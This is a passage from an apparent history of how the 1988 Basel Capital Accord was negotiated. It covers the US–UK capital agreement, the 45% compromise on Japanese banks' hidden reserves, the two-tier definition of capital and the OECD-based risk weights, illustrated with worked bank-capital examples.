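The agreement did not establish whether 8.1% was enough. The two countries intended to set and publish a common minimum, but according to the American press release, it was "not being established at this time". Supervisors would also require most banks to meet a higher figure, set individually for each bank and kept confidential. The Bank of England expected this figure to be significantly above the common minimum for the great majority of banks.

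The level of the new minimum would largely determine who had to change. American regulators planned to keep their simple ratio, which required primary capital of 5.5% of assets, so the bank in the example would need 5.5 under that rule. The new ratio would require more only if its minimum were above 7.4% (5.5 divided by 74.5). With a lower minimum, the old rule would still require more capital from this bank, but a bank with more guarantees and fewer government securities might have to raise capital to meet the new one.

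Leaving the minimum ratio until later probably made agreement easier, because supervisors could argue about whether a guarantee is as risky as a loan without knowing exactly which of their banks would fall short. The confidential targets made competitive equality hard to check. If London asked one bank for 9% and Washington asked its rival for 8%, neither bank would know the other's target. The published minimum limited how far either country could favour its own banks, but each supervisor could still be stricter or more lenient above it.

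### The March supplement on swaps

The January paper also left out swaps and foreign exchange contracts. By June 1985 the ten largest American banks had interest rate swaps with a notional value equal to 14% of their total assets, and foreign exchange contracts equal to 105%. The Bank of England had been studying how to count these contracts for about a year before the talks, but the American agencies had started only a few months before, so the two sides gave the problem to a special task force. Lichtenstein (1988), in *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence*, dates the resulting joint proposal to 4 March 1987. The Federal Reserve issued *Board seeks public comment on proposal to incorporate credit risks* (1987) on 18 March.

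In a simple interest rate swap, a company pays a bank a fixed rate on, say, $100 million, and the bank pays the company a rate that moves with the market. Neither hands over the $100 million, so if the company fails, the bank can lose only the value of the contract. If market rates have fallen by then, the company's fixed payments have become more valuable, and the bank would have to pay someone to replace them.

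Under the supplement, a bank added the contract's current value to an estimate of how much that value might change before the contract ended. If replacing a swap would cost $3 million and the estimate added $2 million, the bank counted the swap as a $5 million loan and applied the customer's risk weight. Collateral and government guarantees could lower the weight but not the $5 million. The supplement exempted currency trades for immediate settlement and contracts traded on exchanges.

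According to a Reuters report, *U.S., Britain Agree Further Bank Capital Proposals*, the two authorities wanted banks to hold adequate capital for future losses but feared that "overly stringent capital requirements might unnecessarily affect" their banks' ability to price contracts such as swaps competitively. This is much the same as Kapstein's "regulator's dilemma". By March 1987 the two countries no longer had to fear each other's rules, but their banks still faced competition from banks elsewhere that sold swaps.

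### How others received the agreement

The MP Robert McCrindle asked the Chancellor how likely other major banking countries were to adopt similar requirements, with a view to global banking supervision. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, the Treasury minister Ian Stewart replied on 16 January that the agreement was "an important advance" and that the two authorities were already discussing it with supervisors in Europe and Japan. He said it was too early to say what the next steps might be.

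American newspapers were less cautious. The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain, US chart regulations to ease risks in global banking* said banks in both countries would soon have to meet the same minimum standards, although the authorities had not set a minimum and were still asking for comments. It credited Paul Volcker and Robin Leigh-Pemberton with pushing the agreement through and said analysts expected the two countries to lobby Japan next.

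The same article said American bankers welcomed the news, mainly because of Japan. It put the Japanese capital requirement at about 2% of assets, against 6% in the United States. "It doesn't cost as much for a Japanese bank to book a loan," said Kirk Willison of the American Bankers Association. If each point of capital adds a tenth of a point to the loan rate, as in the earlier example, a four-point gap would cost a company $80,000 a year on a $20 million loan. This estimate assumes that Japanese and American shareholders expected the same return, and the 2% excludes the unrealised gains that Japanese supervisors also counted as capital. Willison also complained that American savings institutions and finance companies, such as the lending arm of General Motors, did not have to meet the standards.

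Dennis Aronowitz, who directed a centre for banking law at Boston University, told the newspaper that the "real concern" was whether banks had enough capital for losses on loans to developing countries. The new weights did not single out those loans, so the agreement could address this concern only through the overall amount of capital it required banks to hold, which it did not yet specify.

Many bankers objected to deducting all intangible assets, arguing that some had real value and supervisors could judge them case by case. They also feared losing takeover contests to companies that did not face bank capital rules. The New York Fed's article countered that nobody could be sure how much cash a bank could raise from goodwill, the premium it paid for a competitor, and that a bank in trouble cannot use goodwill to pay depositors.

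The agreement was also relevant to banks outside the two countries. The banking commissioner in Hong Kong, then under British rule, listed it first among three further factors that would affect supervision there, according to *Hong Kong Commissioner of Banking's annual report for 1986* (1987), a file from Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office.

It is harder to say whether London and Washington would have gone ahead alone. The Bank stated in its notice that both intended to introduce the system as soon as possible after the consultation, and the detail of the swaps proposal suggests that they meant to use it. The American agencies also published draft regulations, but Lichtenstein, a law professor at Boston College, reports that they put off final action until more countries had joined. She regarded the joint proposal as the agencies' response to American banks' complaints about foreign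 competition. British banks were only part of that competition.

The joint paper expressed the hope that the British and American approach would "provide a basis which other countries can follow". Officials from the two countries had already begun talks with the Japanese banking authorities in late 1986, while still finishing their own agreement.

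## Japan and its banks' hidden reserves

When American and British officials approached Tokyo in late 1986, Japan's own capital standard for its international banks was about six months old. The Ministry of Finance, which regulated the banks, let them count 70% of the unrealised gains on their securities as capital. The US–UK proposal did not allow this. The two sides argued until September 1987, when they agreed that banks could count 45%.

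### Where the gains came from

Japanese banks normally kept shares in their books at the purchase price. If a bank bought a share for 100 yen in the 1950s and could sell it for 300 yen in 1986, its accounts would not show the gain of 200 yen. Supervisors called such gains hidden reserves. Jeffrey Bardos of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noted that only the bank and its home supervisor knew how large these reserves were.

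Tamura's doctoral thesis, *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation* (2005), which is based partly on interviews with Japanese officials, traces many of these shareholdings to the years after the Second World War. A 1947 law barred industrial companies from owning shares in other companies but allowed a bank to own up to 5% of a company. Banks that had belonged to the big pre-war family conglomerates then bought shares in one another. In the 1980s Dai-Ichi Kangyo Bank owned 3.4% of the Long-Term Credit Bank of Japan, which owned 2.7% of Dai-Ichi Kangyo.

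When a bank lost money on its loans, it could sell some of its old shares and use the profit to cover the loss. Japanese bankers therefore regarded the gains as a usable reserve, and their experience supported this view.

### The guidelines of May 1986

The ministry tried to strengthen capital rules when Japan revised its banking law in 1981, but the banks defeated the attempt. It tried again in May 1986 with guidelines that had no legal force. Every bank was to hold capital of at least 4% of its assets, without counting hidden reserves. A bank with foreign branches was also to reach 6%, but for this test it could count 70% of its hidden reserves. Its overseas assets, weighted by risk, were to stay below 3.5 times its capital.

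Tamura describes the 70% as a compromise. The banks wanted to count more of their gains, while ministry officials wanted to count less because they feared that relying more on gains would make a bank's safety depend more on share prices. The remaining 30% was a margin for falls in the market.

Every large bank passed easily with the gains included, but none of the 13 city banks (the big commercial banks with national networks) reached 4% without them. The table shows the ratios of four city banks, in percent.

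| | Without gains, March 1987 | Without gains, September 1987 | With 70% of gains, March 1987 | With 70% of gains, September 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daiwa | 3.59 | 3.46 | 10.82 | 11.92 |
| Mitsubishi | 3.2 | 3.2 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| Dai-Ichi Kangyo | 2.87 | 2.98 | 9.66 | 9.99 |
| Hokkaido Takushoku | 2.59 | 2.75 | 8.73 | 9.37 |

Tamura describes the second ratio as a share of all assets in one place and of risk-weighted assets in another, so the two pairs of columns may not be strictly comparable. In the first pair, Daiwa had the highest ratio of the 13 banks in March 1987 and Hokkaido Takushoku the lowest, and eight of the 13 ratios fell over the next six months. The ministry had no power to punish the banks, which may also have felt they had time because the advisory council that proposed the ratios in 1985 had suggested a 1990 deadline.

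Suppose a bank has weighted assets of 100, equity of 4 and hidden reserves of 8. Counting 70% of the reserves adds 5.6, which brings its capital to 9.6 and its capital ratio to 9.6%. If the reserves don't count, the ratio is 4%. The negotiators had to decide where between these two figures such a bank's ratio should fall.

### From New York to Basel

In November 1986 Gerald Corrigan, president of the New York Fed, asked Toyoo Gyoten, Japan's vice minister of finance for international affairs, to send officials to New York. Three of them met Corrigan in early December. Over dinner he told them, with few details, that the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England would soon announce an agreement on capital, and he asked whether Japan might be interested in joining. The officials took no position and went home to discuss it within the ministry and with the banks.

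The banks disliked the proposal. They suspected that its real purpose was to slow their growth by removing their advantage in funding costs, and they blamed American criticism of their capital on a "Japan-bashing mood". Mitsui Bank, whose president chaired the national federation of bankers' associations, sent comments to the authorities in all three countries. It argued that banks' unrealised gains were large and had worked well as a buffer, that property or mortgages secured most Japanese loans, and that Japanese supervisors continuously monitored the quality of banks' assets. Tamura finds these claims less than convincing from banks that were not meeting Japan's own standard, but their failure to meet it doesn't answer the argument that unrealised gains had worked as a buffer.

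In April 1987 the Basel Committee decided to work towards a common standard based on the US–UK proposal. The Japanese members objected. They wanted to count their banks' hidden reserves, which were unrealised gains on shares, as capital, but most of the other members opposed this. The Americans and British said share prices were too volatile, and the West Germans opposed any widening of the definition of capital. The Japanese refused to commit themselves fully unless at least some of these gains counted as capital.

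The British were not entirely consistent, because they let their own banks count increases in the value of their premises as capital. Property prices also fall, and a bank can't easily sell its head office to cover a bad loan. But British banks had to record the increases in their published accounts, whereas outsiders could not see Japanese banks' hidden reserves.

### Threats to market access

According to Blom, American authorities postponed licences for several Japanese banks seeking to enter the US market, and American and British policymakers made statements meant to pressure Tokyo to conform. He writes that this brought Japan into the negotiations. He also endorses an earlier history by Duncan Wood, who argued that threats of exclusion were necessary to secure the Accord.

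If this is right, American and British regulators used their power over foreign banks' business to make another state negotiate. But Blom does not name the banks or officials, or date the postponements or statements, so it's impossible to tell whether a particular licence was late because of the capital talks or for some other reason. His next footnote, to work by the political scientist Hyoung-kyu Chey, supports a different claim, that the ministry did not think Japanese banks needed more capital.

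Blom places the threat after the US–UK agreement of January 1987, but Japanese officials had gone to New York a month earlier, and a British minister told Parliament in mid-January that discussions with Japan were under way. By 22 March, according to a Japanese newspaper report that Tamura cites, the ministry's officials expected an international agreement within one or two years and a minimum ratio of 7% to 9%. They were already planning for a common standard, although they rejected the US–UK definition of capital in April. Pressure in the spring could still have influenced the terms they accepted in June and September.

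Bardos gives a friendlier account, writing in the winter of 1987–88 that senior Japanese officials had indicated "both publicly and privately" that they were committed to strengthening international banks, partly through closer cooperation among supervisors. This led the Americans and British to think a three-way agreement might be possible. Tamura says much the same in nearly the same words, so he is probably repeating Bardos rather than confirming him. Bardos's employer was one of the negotiators and had little reason to publicize threats. Officials who favour cooperation in general may still need pressure to accept a particular rule.

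Japanese banks bought American banks both before and after the talks, so the American market was open to them at both times. Sanwa Bank bought Lloyds Bank California in 1986, Mitsubishi Bank took control of a New York trust company in January 1987, and Bank of Tokyo bought Union Bank of California in 1988. But these dates leave room for a delay of several months in the spring of 1987, and the list doesn't include failed purchases. When Sumitomo Bank bought 12.5% of the investment bank Goldman Sachs in 1986, American supervisors required it to remain a passive investor. They could clearly impose conditions on Japanese banks, although Tamura does not connect this condition with capital.

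There is better evidence that Japanese banks feared losing access. Tamura writes that they saw the US–UK proposal as a real threat of market closure and believed that exclusion from New York and London would be disastrous. They had a lot to lose, since their share of US business loans rose from less than 1% to 13% in the decade to the end of 1987, and their share of bank assets in Britain rose from 16.9% in 1982 to 24% in 1988. However, Tamura cites an article by Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors, who argue that the Accord was coercive, for the claim that the banks had no choice but to negotiate, so his account is not independent support for theirs.

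The banks learned about the negotiations mainly from the ministry. Its officials wanted the banks to raise capital, so they leaked information selectively and warned that the terms might be severe. They therefore had a reason to exaggerate the foreign danger, and the banks' fear does not prove that Washington threatened them.

Threats would also have carried some risk for the Americans, who needed Japan's agreement. The president of the Bank of Boston complained in May 1987 that the US–UK proposal left out Japan, "which now had seven of the top ten banks in the world". Without Japan, the proposal would have raised American banks' costs without affecting the competitors they complained about most. The United States could have excluded those competitors from its own market, but they could still have lent elsewhere.

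Marc Levinson, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a third explanation, which doesn't require an explicit threat. In *Faulty Basel* (2010), he writes that Japan joined because it feared that a plan shaped by London and Washington would harm its undercapitalised banks. Joining let the ministry change the plan, which it did. This explanation fits the dated events best, but Blom's claim about licences may still be true. A Federal Reserve file showing that officials held up a named bank's application in early 1987 because of its capital would be strong evidence for that claim.

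### The bargain in Tokyo

In early June 1987 William Taylor of the Federal Reserve led a delegation to Japan. The Americans still did not accept hidden reserves as capital. Japan's Ministry of Finance responded with estimates of the capital ratios that the largest banks in the three countries would have under the US–UK formula. The ratios were very high for British banks, very low for Japanese banks, and in between for American banks.

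The ministry then compared these figures with credit ratings. Moody's gave nine Japanese banks its highest rating and rated all the major ones Aa2, its third-highest grade, or better. Among the big American banks, only J.P. Morgan still had the highest rating. Bad domestic loans to oil companies and farmers had added to the American banks' losses from the debt crisis. Japanese officials argued that a formula could hardly be right if it ranked the banks investors trusted most as the weakest.

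Japanese banks' high credit ratings did not show that they had enough capital. A credit rating measures how likely a bank's lenders are to be repaid, and the Japanese government had a policy of not letting any bank fail. Tamura notes that foreign rating agencies treated this support as a reason for the high ratings. A bank with little capital could therefore earn a top rating because its lenders expected the state to cover its losses. Capital requirements are meant to reduce the need for such rescues.

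By the end of the meeting, the Americans had nevertheless implied that part of the gains would count, and the Japanese said they would join the effort to write common rules. A newspaper report from June 1987 supports the claim that the Americans conceded. Tamura's account of the argument comes from Kosuke Nakahira, who headed the ministry's Banking Bureau at the time and spoke to him in 1999. Nakahira may have remembered his side's case as more persuasive than the Americans found it. They could also have conceded simply because they needed Japan.

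Later that month, at a Basel Committee meeting in Brussels, the Japanese accepted the new proposal in principle. The Committee agreed to divide capital into two classes. The first consisted of shareholders' equity and retained profits, and the second was for weaker items on which countries disagreed. Hidden reserves could go into the second class, so other countries did not have to accept them as equal to equity.

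The ministry also wanted a lower risk weight for loans secured by collateral, which Japanese banks demanded even from their best customers. The final rules partly granted this. The ministry's other aim was to protect Japanese banks' holdings of one another's shares. The Committee let each country decide whether banks should deduct such holdings from capital, which also suited American banks that held shares in other banks.

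### Why 45%

In August 1987 the Japanese bankers' federation stopped insisting that banks be allowed to count 70% of their hidden reserves as capital. "We can't accept zero, but we are flexible," it said. Share prices were rising fast, so the banks expected to meet a stricter rule without much trouble. On 13 September American, British and Japanese regulators met in London and agreed that banks could count 45% of their hidden reserves in the second class of capital.

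A former ministry official told Tamura that the 45% figure reflected tax. A Japanese bank that sold shares at a profit paid 50% to 60% of the gain in tax and kept 40% to 50%, the midpoint of which is 45%. An even compromise between zero and 70% would have produced 35%, so the tax explanation fits better.

The choices below are for a bank with weighted assets of 100, equity of 4 and gains of 8. Because weighted assets are 100, the amount of capital is also the capital ratio in percent.

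| Rule | Gains counted | Total capital |
|---|---|---|
| No gains count | 0 | 4.0 |
| Japan's 1986 guidelines (70%) | 5.6 | 9.6 |
| Three-way agreement (45%) | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Three-way agreement after the gains halve | 1.8 | 5.8 |

The bank could turn its gains into equity by selling all the shares it held and buying them back. It would pay about 4.4 in tax and add 3.6 to its retained profits. The 45% rule let it count the same 3.6 without selling the shares or paying the tax, but only in the second class of capital.

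The calculation allows for tax but not for a fall in prices. The 1986 guidelines took off 30% for price falls and ignored tax. Allowing for both would mean counting 45% of 70%, or 31.5%, of the gains. The bank could then count only 2.5 of its gains, and its capital would be 6.5.

Falling share prices matter because gains shrink faster than prices do. Suppose the bank paid 4 for shares now worth 12, for the gain of 8. If prices drop by a third, the shares are worth 8 and the gain halves to 4. The bank's capital falls from 7.6 to 5.8, although it has sold nothing and made no bad loans. To get back to 7.6%, it must raise 1.8 in new equity, nearly half its existing equity, or cut its weighted assets by about 24. Shareholders are least likely to supply the money just after the market has fallen, and if many banks cut lending at once, the economy suffers too. *Impacts of the Basle Capital Standard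 on Japanese Banks' Behavior* (Ito and Sasaki, 2002) describes how Japanese banks' countable gains shrank when share prices fell after 1990.

In a rising market, the rule added ¥45 to a bank's capital for every extra ¥100 of gains, enough to support nearly ¥600 of new company loans at a capital ratio of 7.6%. Because banks held shares in one another, a rise in bank share prices could increase the capital of many banks at once without any new money from outside investors.

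The cut from 70% to 45% reduced some banks' capital by less than it seems. The Basel Committee's December 1987 paper capped the second class of capital at the size of the first, so even at 70% the bank in the example could have counted at most 4 of its gains. Its capital would have been 8, only 0.4 more than at 45%. Banks with smaller gains relative to their equity would have lost the full difference.

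Both the ministry and the banks were satisfied with the Accord. In June 1988, the Los Angeles Times article *Capital Reserve Rules May Help Japan's Banks* cited Tokyo analysts who said the new rules might make Japanese banks stronger competitors, partly because the banks would have to become more profitable. Quillin, who has studied how Japan implemented the Accord, reports that financial markets in the late 1980s saw it as a victory for Japanese banks. Relying partly on Tamura, he also credits Japan with significant influence on the final text.

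### What the ministry wanted

Tamura argues that the ministry wanted the gains to count internationally, so that Japanese banks would stay competitive, but also wanted stricter capital rules at home than the banks would accept, and that foreign pressure (*gaiatsu*) helped it to get them. On this view, American demands strengthened one side of an argument that Japanese officials and bankers had been having since at least 1981.

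Some of the ministry's actions fit this account. In 1987 it announced that it would apply risk weights to domestic as well as foreign assets and cut the limit on overseas assets from 3.5 to 2.5 times capital. The Basel Committee agreed on its own rules before either plan took effect. The banks also began raising money in the stock market in April 1987, after the ministry's warnings and while investors were keen to buy, and raised about 10 trillion yen over three years. But their assets grew at much the same pace as their capital, so the new money mostly supported more lending and did little to make the banks safer.

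The ministry had less success in helping banks meet stricter rules. It wanted them to package loans and sell them to investors, so that they would need capital for fewer assets. Housing loans, about a tenth of the city banks' assets, were the obvious candidates. But a separate group of long-term credit banks had the exclusive right to sell a certain kind of bond, and they opposed a new investment that would compete with it. Disputes within the financial industry also held back plans for new kinds of shares and convertible bonds. Subordinated debt caused the fewest disputes, so banks came to rely on it despite its cost.

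Chey is more sceptical about the ministry. According to Blom's summary of his work, Japanese officials recognised in the early 1980s that falling too far out of line with other countries could cause friction. They designed a standard that resembled foreign ones but, by counting 70% of the gains as capital, did not require Japanese banks to hold more. In Chey's account the officials thought their banks had enough capital, whereas Tamura argues that they wanted more but lost to the banks.

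The evidence doesn't fully settle this disagreement. Tamura relies heavily on interviews with former officials, who spoke after a banking crisis and had reason to present themselves as frustrated reformers. The 1987 measures could also have been a show for foreign negotiators, and Tamura accepts that they served that purpose too. But the ministry had sought stricter rules in 1981, well before the Americans made any demands, and in 1992 it finally got a capital requirement into Japanese law. The ministry may have sincerely wanted both stricter rules and success abroad for its banks, as regulators responsible for both often do.

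### Cosmetic compliance

Chey (2006), in *Compliance with international regulatory regimes*, compared how Japan, South Korea and Taiwan applied the Accord between 1988 and 2003. He distinguishes comprehensive compliance, in which a country pursues a rule's purpose, from cosmetic compliance, in which regulators help banks meet the letter of the rule but let them defeat its purpose. Banks in all three countries met the formal requirements for most of the period. South Korea and Taiwan each had a few years of comprehensive compliance, but Japan's compliance was cosmetic throughout. In *New book on the Basel Capital Accord and Japan* (2013), which announced his book on the subject, Chey accordingly disputes the common view that Japan was the Accord's main victim.

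Counting hidden reserves did not by itself make compliance cosmetic. The gains were real wealth, the other countries had agreed to let banks count 45% of them, and a bank could have used the money to cover losses. Chey's charge that compliance was cosmetic is stronger where Japanese regulators used their discretion. In April 1988 the ministry proposed that banks deduct their holdings of one another's shares only if they had arranged them deliberately to raise their capital ratios. It interpreted "deliberately" so narrowly that banks could avoid deducting most of these holdings. Later, when some large banks risked missing the minimum ratio, regulators changed the accounting rules for shares so that the reported ratios looked better.

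Tamura takes a kinder view of the ministry's motives but agrees with much of this. In *Challenges to Japanese Compliance with the Basel Capital Accord* (2005), he too looks to politics to explain why Japan departed from the standards. Chey concludes that pressure from other countries and financial markets helped produce formal compliance in all three countries but could not ensure comprehensive compliance. That required domestic enforcement, which depended on how independent the regulator was, who would bear the cost at home, and whether the authorities could handle banks that failed the test.

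## West Germany, France, the smaller states and the final Accord

By September 1987 American, British and Japanese regulators had settled how much of Japanese banks' hidden reserves would count as capital. The Basel Committee's nine other member countries still had to agree. The Committee published a draft for comment on 10 December 1987 and the final Accord on 15 July 1988.

Accounts differ on when the Committee took up the US–UK proposal. Blom, citing an earlier history by Wolfgang Reinicke, writes that the Committee decided in January 1987 to negotiate an accord on that basis. Jeffrey Bardos of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dates the decision to an April meeting. April is more likely, because Bardos wrote within a year of the events and worked for one of the negotiating institutions. The proposal was also not published until 8 January, and the Japanese members' objections to it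 date from April. The US and UK were already discussing the text with other supervisors in January, which could explain the earlier date.

### What the other members wanted

Markus Lusser, vice-president of the Swiss National Bank, complained about the procedure and, according to Blom, warned that "the willingness to co-operate internationally could suffer damage in the long run". Blom concludes that the Committee's late entry kept the smaller countries out while others fixed the outline of the Accord.

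The complaint was fair about the US–UK agreement and the bargain over hidden reserves, but less fair about the basic design. The Committee had agreed in June to divide capital into two classes, three months before the three-way deal. France had adopted a risk-related standard in 1979, a year before the Bank of England did and more than six years before American regulators proposed one, so risk weights were not an Anglo-American invention that the continent had to accept.

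West Germany pressed for a strict definition of capital. The Basel Committee's December 1987 draft, *Proposals for international convergence of capital measurement and capital standards*, recorded that one member country wanted to limit the international definition to core capital, meaning shareholders' equity and disclosed reserves. The Committee did not name the country, but the position fits West Germany, which had not let its banks count subordinated debt in the 1970s and in April had opposed counting hidden reserves. Such a rule would have been safer, and it would also have stopped foreign banks from using cheaper kinds of capital that West German banks could not.

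France wanted loan-loss reserves to count, because its banks had built up large ones after the Latin American debt crisis. Bardos notes that such reserves were also a significant part of American banks' capital, and major banks added large amounts to them in 1987.

There was a good argument for the French position that loan-loss reserves should count as capital. Suppose two banks hold the same doubtful loans and each has a profit of 3. One puts the 3 into a loan-loss reserve, and the other adds it to retained profits. Both have the same money to absorb losses, but if reserves don't count, the bank that prepared for its losses reports 3 less capital. But if the loans are going to fail, that money will be needed to cover the losses, and the second bank is overstating its capital. Requiring the second bank to set aside reserves too would have solved the problem, but the Committee promised only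 to monitor members' policies on reserves and encourage them to converge.

The Committee followed the US–UK agreement in letting banks count general reserves as capital, but not reserves against particular bad loans. Members promised to agree on a common definition of general reserves before the end of 1990. If they failed, a bank could eventually count general reserves only up to 1.25% of its weighted assets, or exceptionally and temporarily 2%. The Committee published a more precise definition in November 1991, according to the BIS history of its work.

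### One strict class and one for national favourites

Ordinary shareholders' equity was the only kind of capital that every supervisor on the Committee accepted. The Committee therefore built tier 1 from equity and disclosed reserves and required it to make up at least half of a bank's capital. Tier 2 included the items that some countries valued and others distrusted. The table gives the conditions in the final text, the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988).

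| Tier 2 item | Where it mattered | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Profits that banks kept out of their published accounts | A few British banks, among others | The supervisor accepts them, and nothing else has a claim on them |
| Increases in the recorded value of bank premises | Britain | Prudent valuation |
| Unrealised gains on shares | Japan | Only 45% of the gain counts |
| General loan-loss reserves | France, United States | The possible limit of 1.25% of weighted assets |
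| Hybrids of debt and equity | Canada, France, West Germany, Britain, United States | They absorb losses while the bank stays open |
| Subordinated debt with an original term of over five years | Luxembourg, among others | At most half of tier 1, and a fifth less counts each year in the last five years |

The Committee listed examples of acceptable hybrids by country. Even West Germany had an entry, *Genussscheine*, securities that share in a bank's profits and losses, alongside French, British, Canadian and American instruments.

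The Committee did refuse some requests. It rejected counting as capital the gains on bank buildings that stayed in the accounts at their old price, although it had accepted Japanese banks' gains on shares recorded in the same way.

The two tiers made agreement possible because each supervisor could still exclude any tier 2 item at home. West Germany could count only equity and disclosed reserves for its own banks without persuading Japan to do the same. But this left a gap in costs between banks in different countries. Suppose, as before, that deposits cost 6% and equity 16%, and that tier 2 capital costs 8%. Two banks each lend 100 and hold capital of 8.

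| | All equity | Half equity, half tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interest to depositors | 92 × 6% = 5.52 | 92 × 6% = 5.52 |
| Return to shareholders | 8 × 16% = 1.28 | 4 × 16% = 0.64 |
| Cost of tier 2 capital | 0 | 4 × 8% = 0.32 |
| What the loan must earn | 6.80 | 6.48 |

The gap of 0.32 points is four-fifths as large as the gap of 0.40 between a bank with 4 of equity and a bank with 8. Both banks would report a ratio of 8%. The gap would be narrower if tier 2 capital cost more than assumed, but a strict supervisor still had a reason to keep objecting. The unnamed country did so, and in July 1988 the Committee recorded that the country would press for the definition to be reconsidered.

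American banks also gained from a change to tier 1. The final text let banks count preference shares with no repayment date, provided that they never had to make up a skipped dividend. Blom credits the United States with this change. In its note to editors of 11 July 1988, *Outcome of the consultative process on proposals for international convergence*, the Basel Committee said the shares had previously been included by implication. This is hard to reconcile with the December draft, in which a footnote defined equity as ordinary shares, "excluding preferred stock".

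### Country risk and the European Community

Seven of the Committee's twelve countries belonged to the European Community, which was writing its own capital ratio at the same time. The Community's ratio would be legally binding on member states and cover banks and other credit institutions generally, while the Committee's was aimed at banks with significant international business. Officials in Basel and Brussels kept in close contact to prevent conflicts between the two sets of rules, but the rules still conflicted over loans to foreign governments.

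The difficulty was transfer risk, the chance that a borrower's country runs short of foreign currency. The US–UK agreement had left this risk to bank examiners. The original American proposal of January 1986 gave lower weights to loans to industrial economies on a list kept by the IMF, and commentators called the list arbitrary because it was based on development rather than the ability to pay. Bardos describes other methods that the supervisors considered. American examiners had their own country ratings, but these were confidential, so banks and investors could not have checked a capital ratio that depended on them. A list of countries that had recently missed payments would have reflected past trouble, while capital exists to cover future losses.

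In December 1987 most members preferred not to rank countries. Under their approach, claims on a bank's own government would carry a zero or low risk weight and claims on nearly all foreign governments 100%, with exceptions for some local-currency lending and for closely integrated neighbours. Two countries instead wanted to favour a defined group of creditworthy states.

But Community members intended to treat claims on one another's governments and banks as domestic claims. Suppose a French bank and an American bank each bought $100 million of long-term West German government bonds. The French bank might need no capital for them, while the American bank would need $8 million at a ratio of 8%. The five Basel Committee members outside the Community disliked this. In its December draft, the Committee accepted the difference for the time being, arguing that such holdings were tiny compared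 with banks' total business.

The Committee changed its mind within seven months. Every banking association in the Group of Ten asked for some distinction between countries. Banks argued that the risks of lending to industrial and developing countries differed too much to ignore, and that a 100% weight would discourage them from holding major foreign governments' bonds as a reserve of easily sold assets. The Committee said the most important argument was the Community's commitment to equal treatment.

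The final text favoured full members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich industrial countries, as well as countries that had made special lending arrangements with the IMF.

| Claim | December 1987 | July 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign government in the OECD, in foreign currency | Usually 100% | 0%, or a low weight |
| Government outside the OECD, in foreign currency | 100% | 100% |
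| Foreign government, in its own currency and funded in that currency | 20% | 0%, or a low weight |
| Foreign bank, up to one year | 20% | 20% |
| Foreign bank in the OECD, over one year | 100% | 20% |
| Bank outside the OECD, over one year | 100% | 100% |

Blom credits France with the change for OECD banks and describes the revisions after December as minor. They were significant for borrowers, though they may have been minor for most banks' ratios. At the earlier funding costs, a bank had to earn 6.80% on a loan with a 100% weight and only 6.00% on a loan with a zero weight, before allowing for the risk of default. Loans to the Mexican government had the 100% weight, while loans to the Turkish government had the zero weight because Turkey belonged to the OECD. The Committee's note called the distinction "clearly defined, albeit arbitrary". Blom points out that no government outside the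 OECD was present to object.

Seven governments had committed in Brussels to equal treatment, so the other five could either leave European banks with an advantage or extend the preference, and they extended it. Britain, France and West Germany got this result without needing to threaten anyone, but it meant that supervisors ranked countries after all.

### Mortgages, government securities and other choices

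The US–UK agreement had given most home loans a weight of 100%. European supervisors wanted a lower weight because losses on these loans had been low, but American supervisors worried that house prices could drop sharply when a local economy weakened, and they didn't want the rules to favour one part of the economy. The December draft set a 50% weight for loans to people buying a home to live in. The July text extended this to loans on rented housing, since few people owned their homes in several member countries. The lower weight cut the capital needed for a $100,000 mortgage from $8,000 to $4,000.

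One country, again unnamed, also wanted a lower weight for mortgages on other property, such as land and commercial buildings, if the loan was no more than 60% of a strict valuation. The Committee refused and printed the objection in a footnote. It otherwise recognised only cash and the securities of OECD governments and some development banks as collateral, because members' experience of collateral values differed too much. Japan's Ministry of Finance therefore got only part of the relief it wanted for secured loans.

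The question of how to weight home government securities reopened the dispute over interest rate risk, in which the OCC and the FDIC had dissented in January 1987. Several Committee members agreed with the two agencies. The Committee let each country choose a zero weight or a low one, such as 10% for all the securities, or 10% for those maturing in under a year and 20% for the rest. By early 1988 the Federal Reserve was proposing a zero weight for US government securities maturing in 91 days or less and 10% for longer ones, which was much closer to what the OCC and the FDIC had wanted.

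Supervisors could also weight claims on their own country's local authorities and similar public bodies at 0, 10, 20 or 50%, while the same claims on another OECD country's public bodies carried 20%. They could choose between two ways of measuring the risk on swaps.

The choice of method for swaps could double a bank's capital requirement. Suppose a bank agreed an eighteen-month, $100 million interest rate swap with a company, and the contract had no value yet. Under the method that most members preferred, which resembled the US–UK supplement, the bank added 0.5% of the $100 million to the contract's current value and counted $500,000. Under the simpler method, it ignored the current value and counted 1%, or $1 million. The Committee applied a weight of 50% to most companies that traded swaps, so the bank needed $20,000 of capital under the first method and $40,000 under the second. If interest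 rates moved in the bank's favour, the first method would soon give the higher figure.

The Basel Committee judged that the differences in risk weights would have a negligible effect on overall ratios and promised to monitor those differences. But even a small difference could decide whether a bank near the minimum ratio met it.

### One bank under the final rules

The bank used to illustrate the US–UK agreement has capital of 6 and assets of 100, of which 40 are home government securities. If its supervisor gives those securities a zero weight, its weighted assets fall from 74.5 to 72.

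| Item | Amount | Weighted, US–UK agreement | Weighted, Basel Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home government securities, a year or less to run | 20 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Home government securities, over a year to run | 20 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Loans to other banks, a year or less to run | 10 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Loans to companies | 50 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Guarantees of company debt | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Three-year commitments to companies | 20 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
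| Total | | 74.5 | 72.0 |

The zero weight on government securities removes 7 from the bank's risk-weighted assets, and the cut from 25% to 20% in the weight on short loans to banks removes another 0.5. The Committee also raised the conversion factor for a three-year commitment from 25% to 50%, which adds 5. Risk-weighted assets therefore fall by 2.5, and the capital ratio rises from 8.1% to 8.3%. The bank needs 5.76 of capital to meet the 8% minimum, so it passes with 0.24 to spare.

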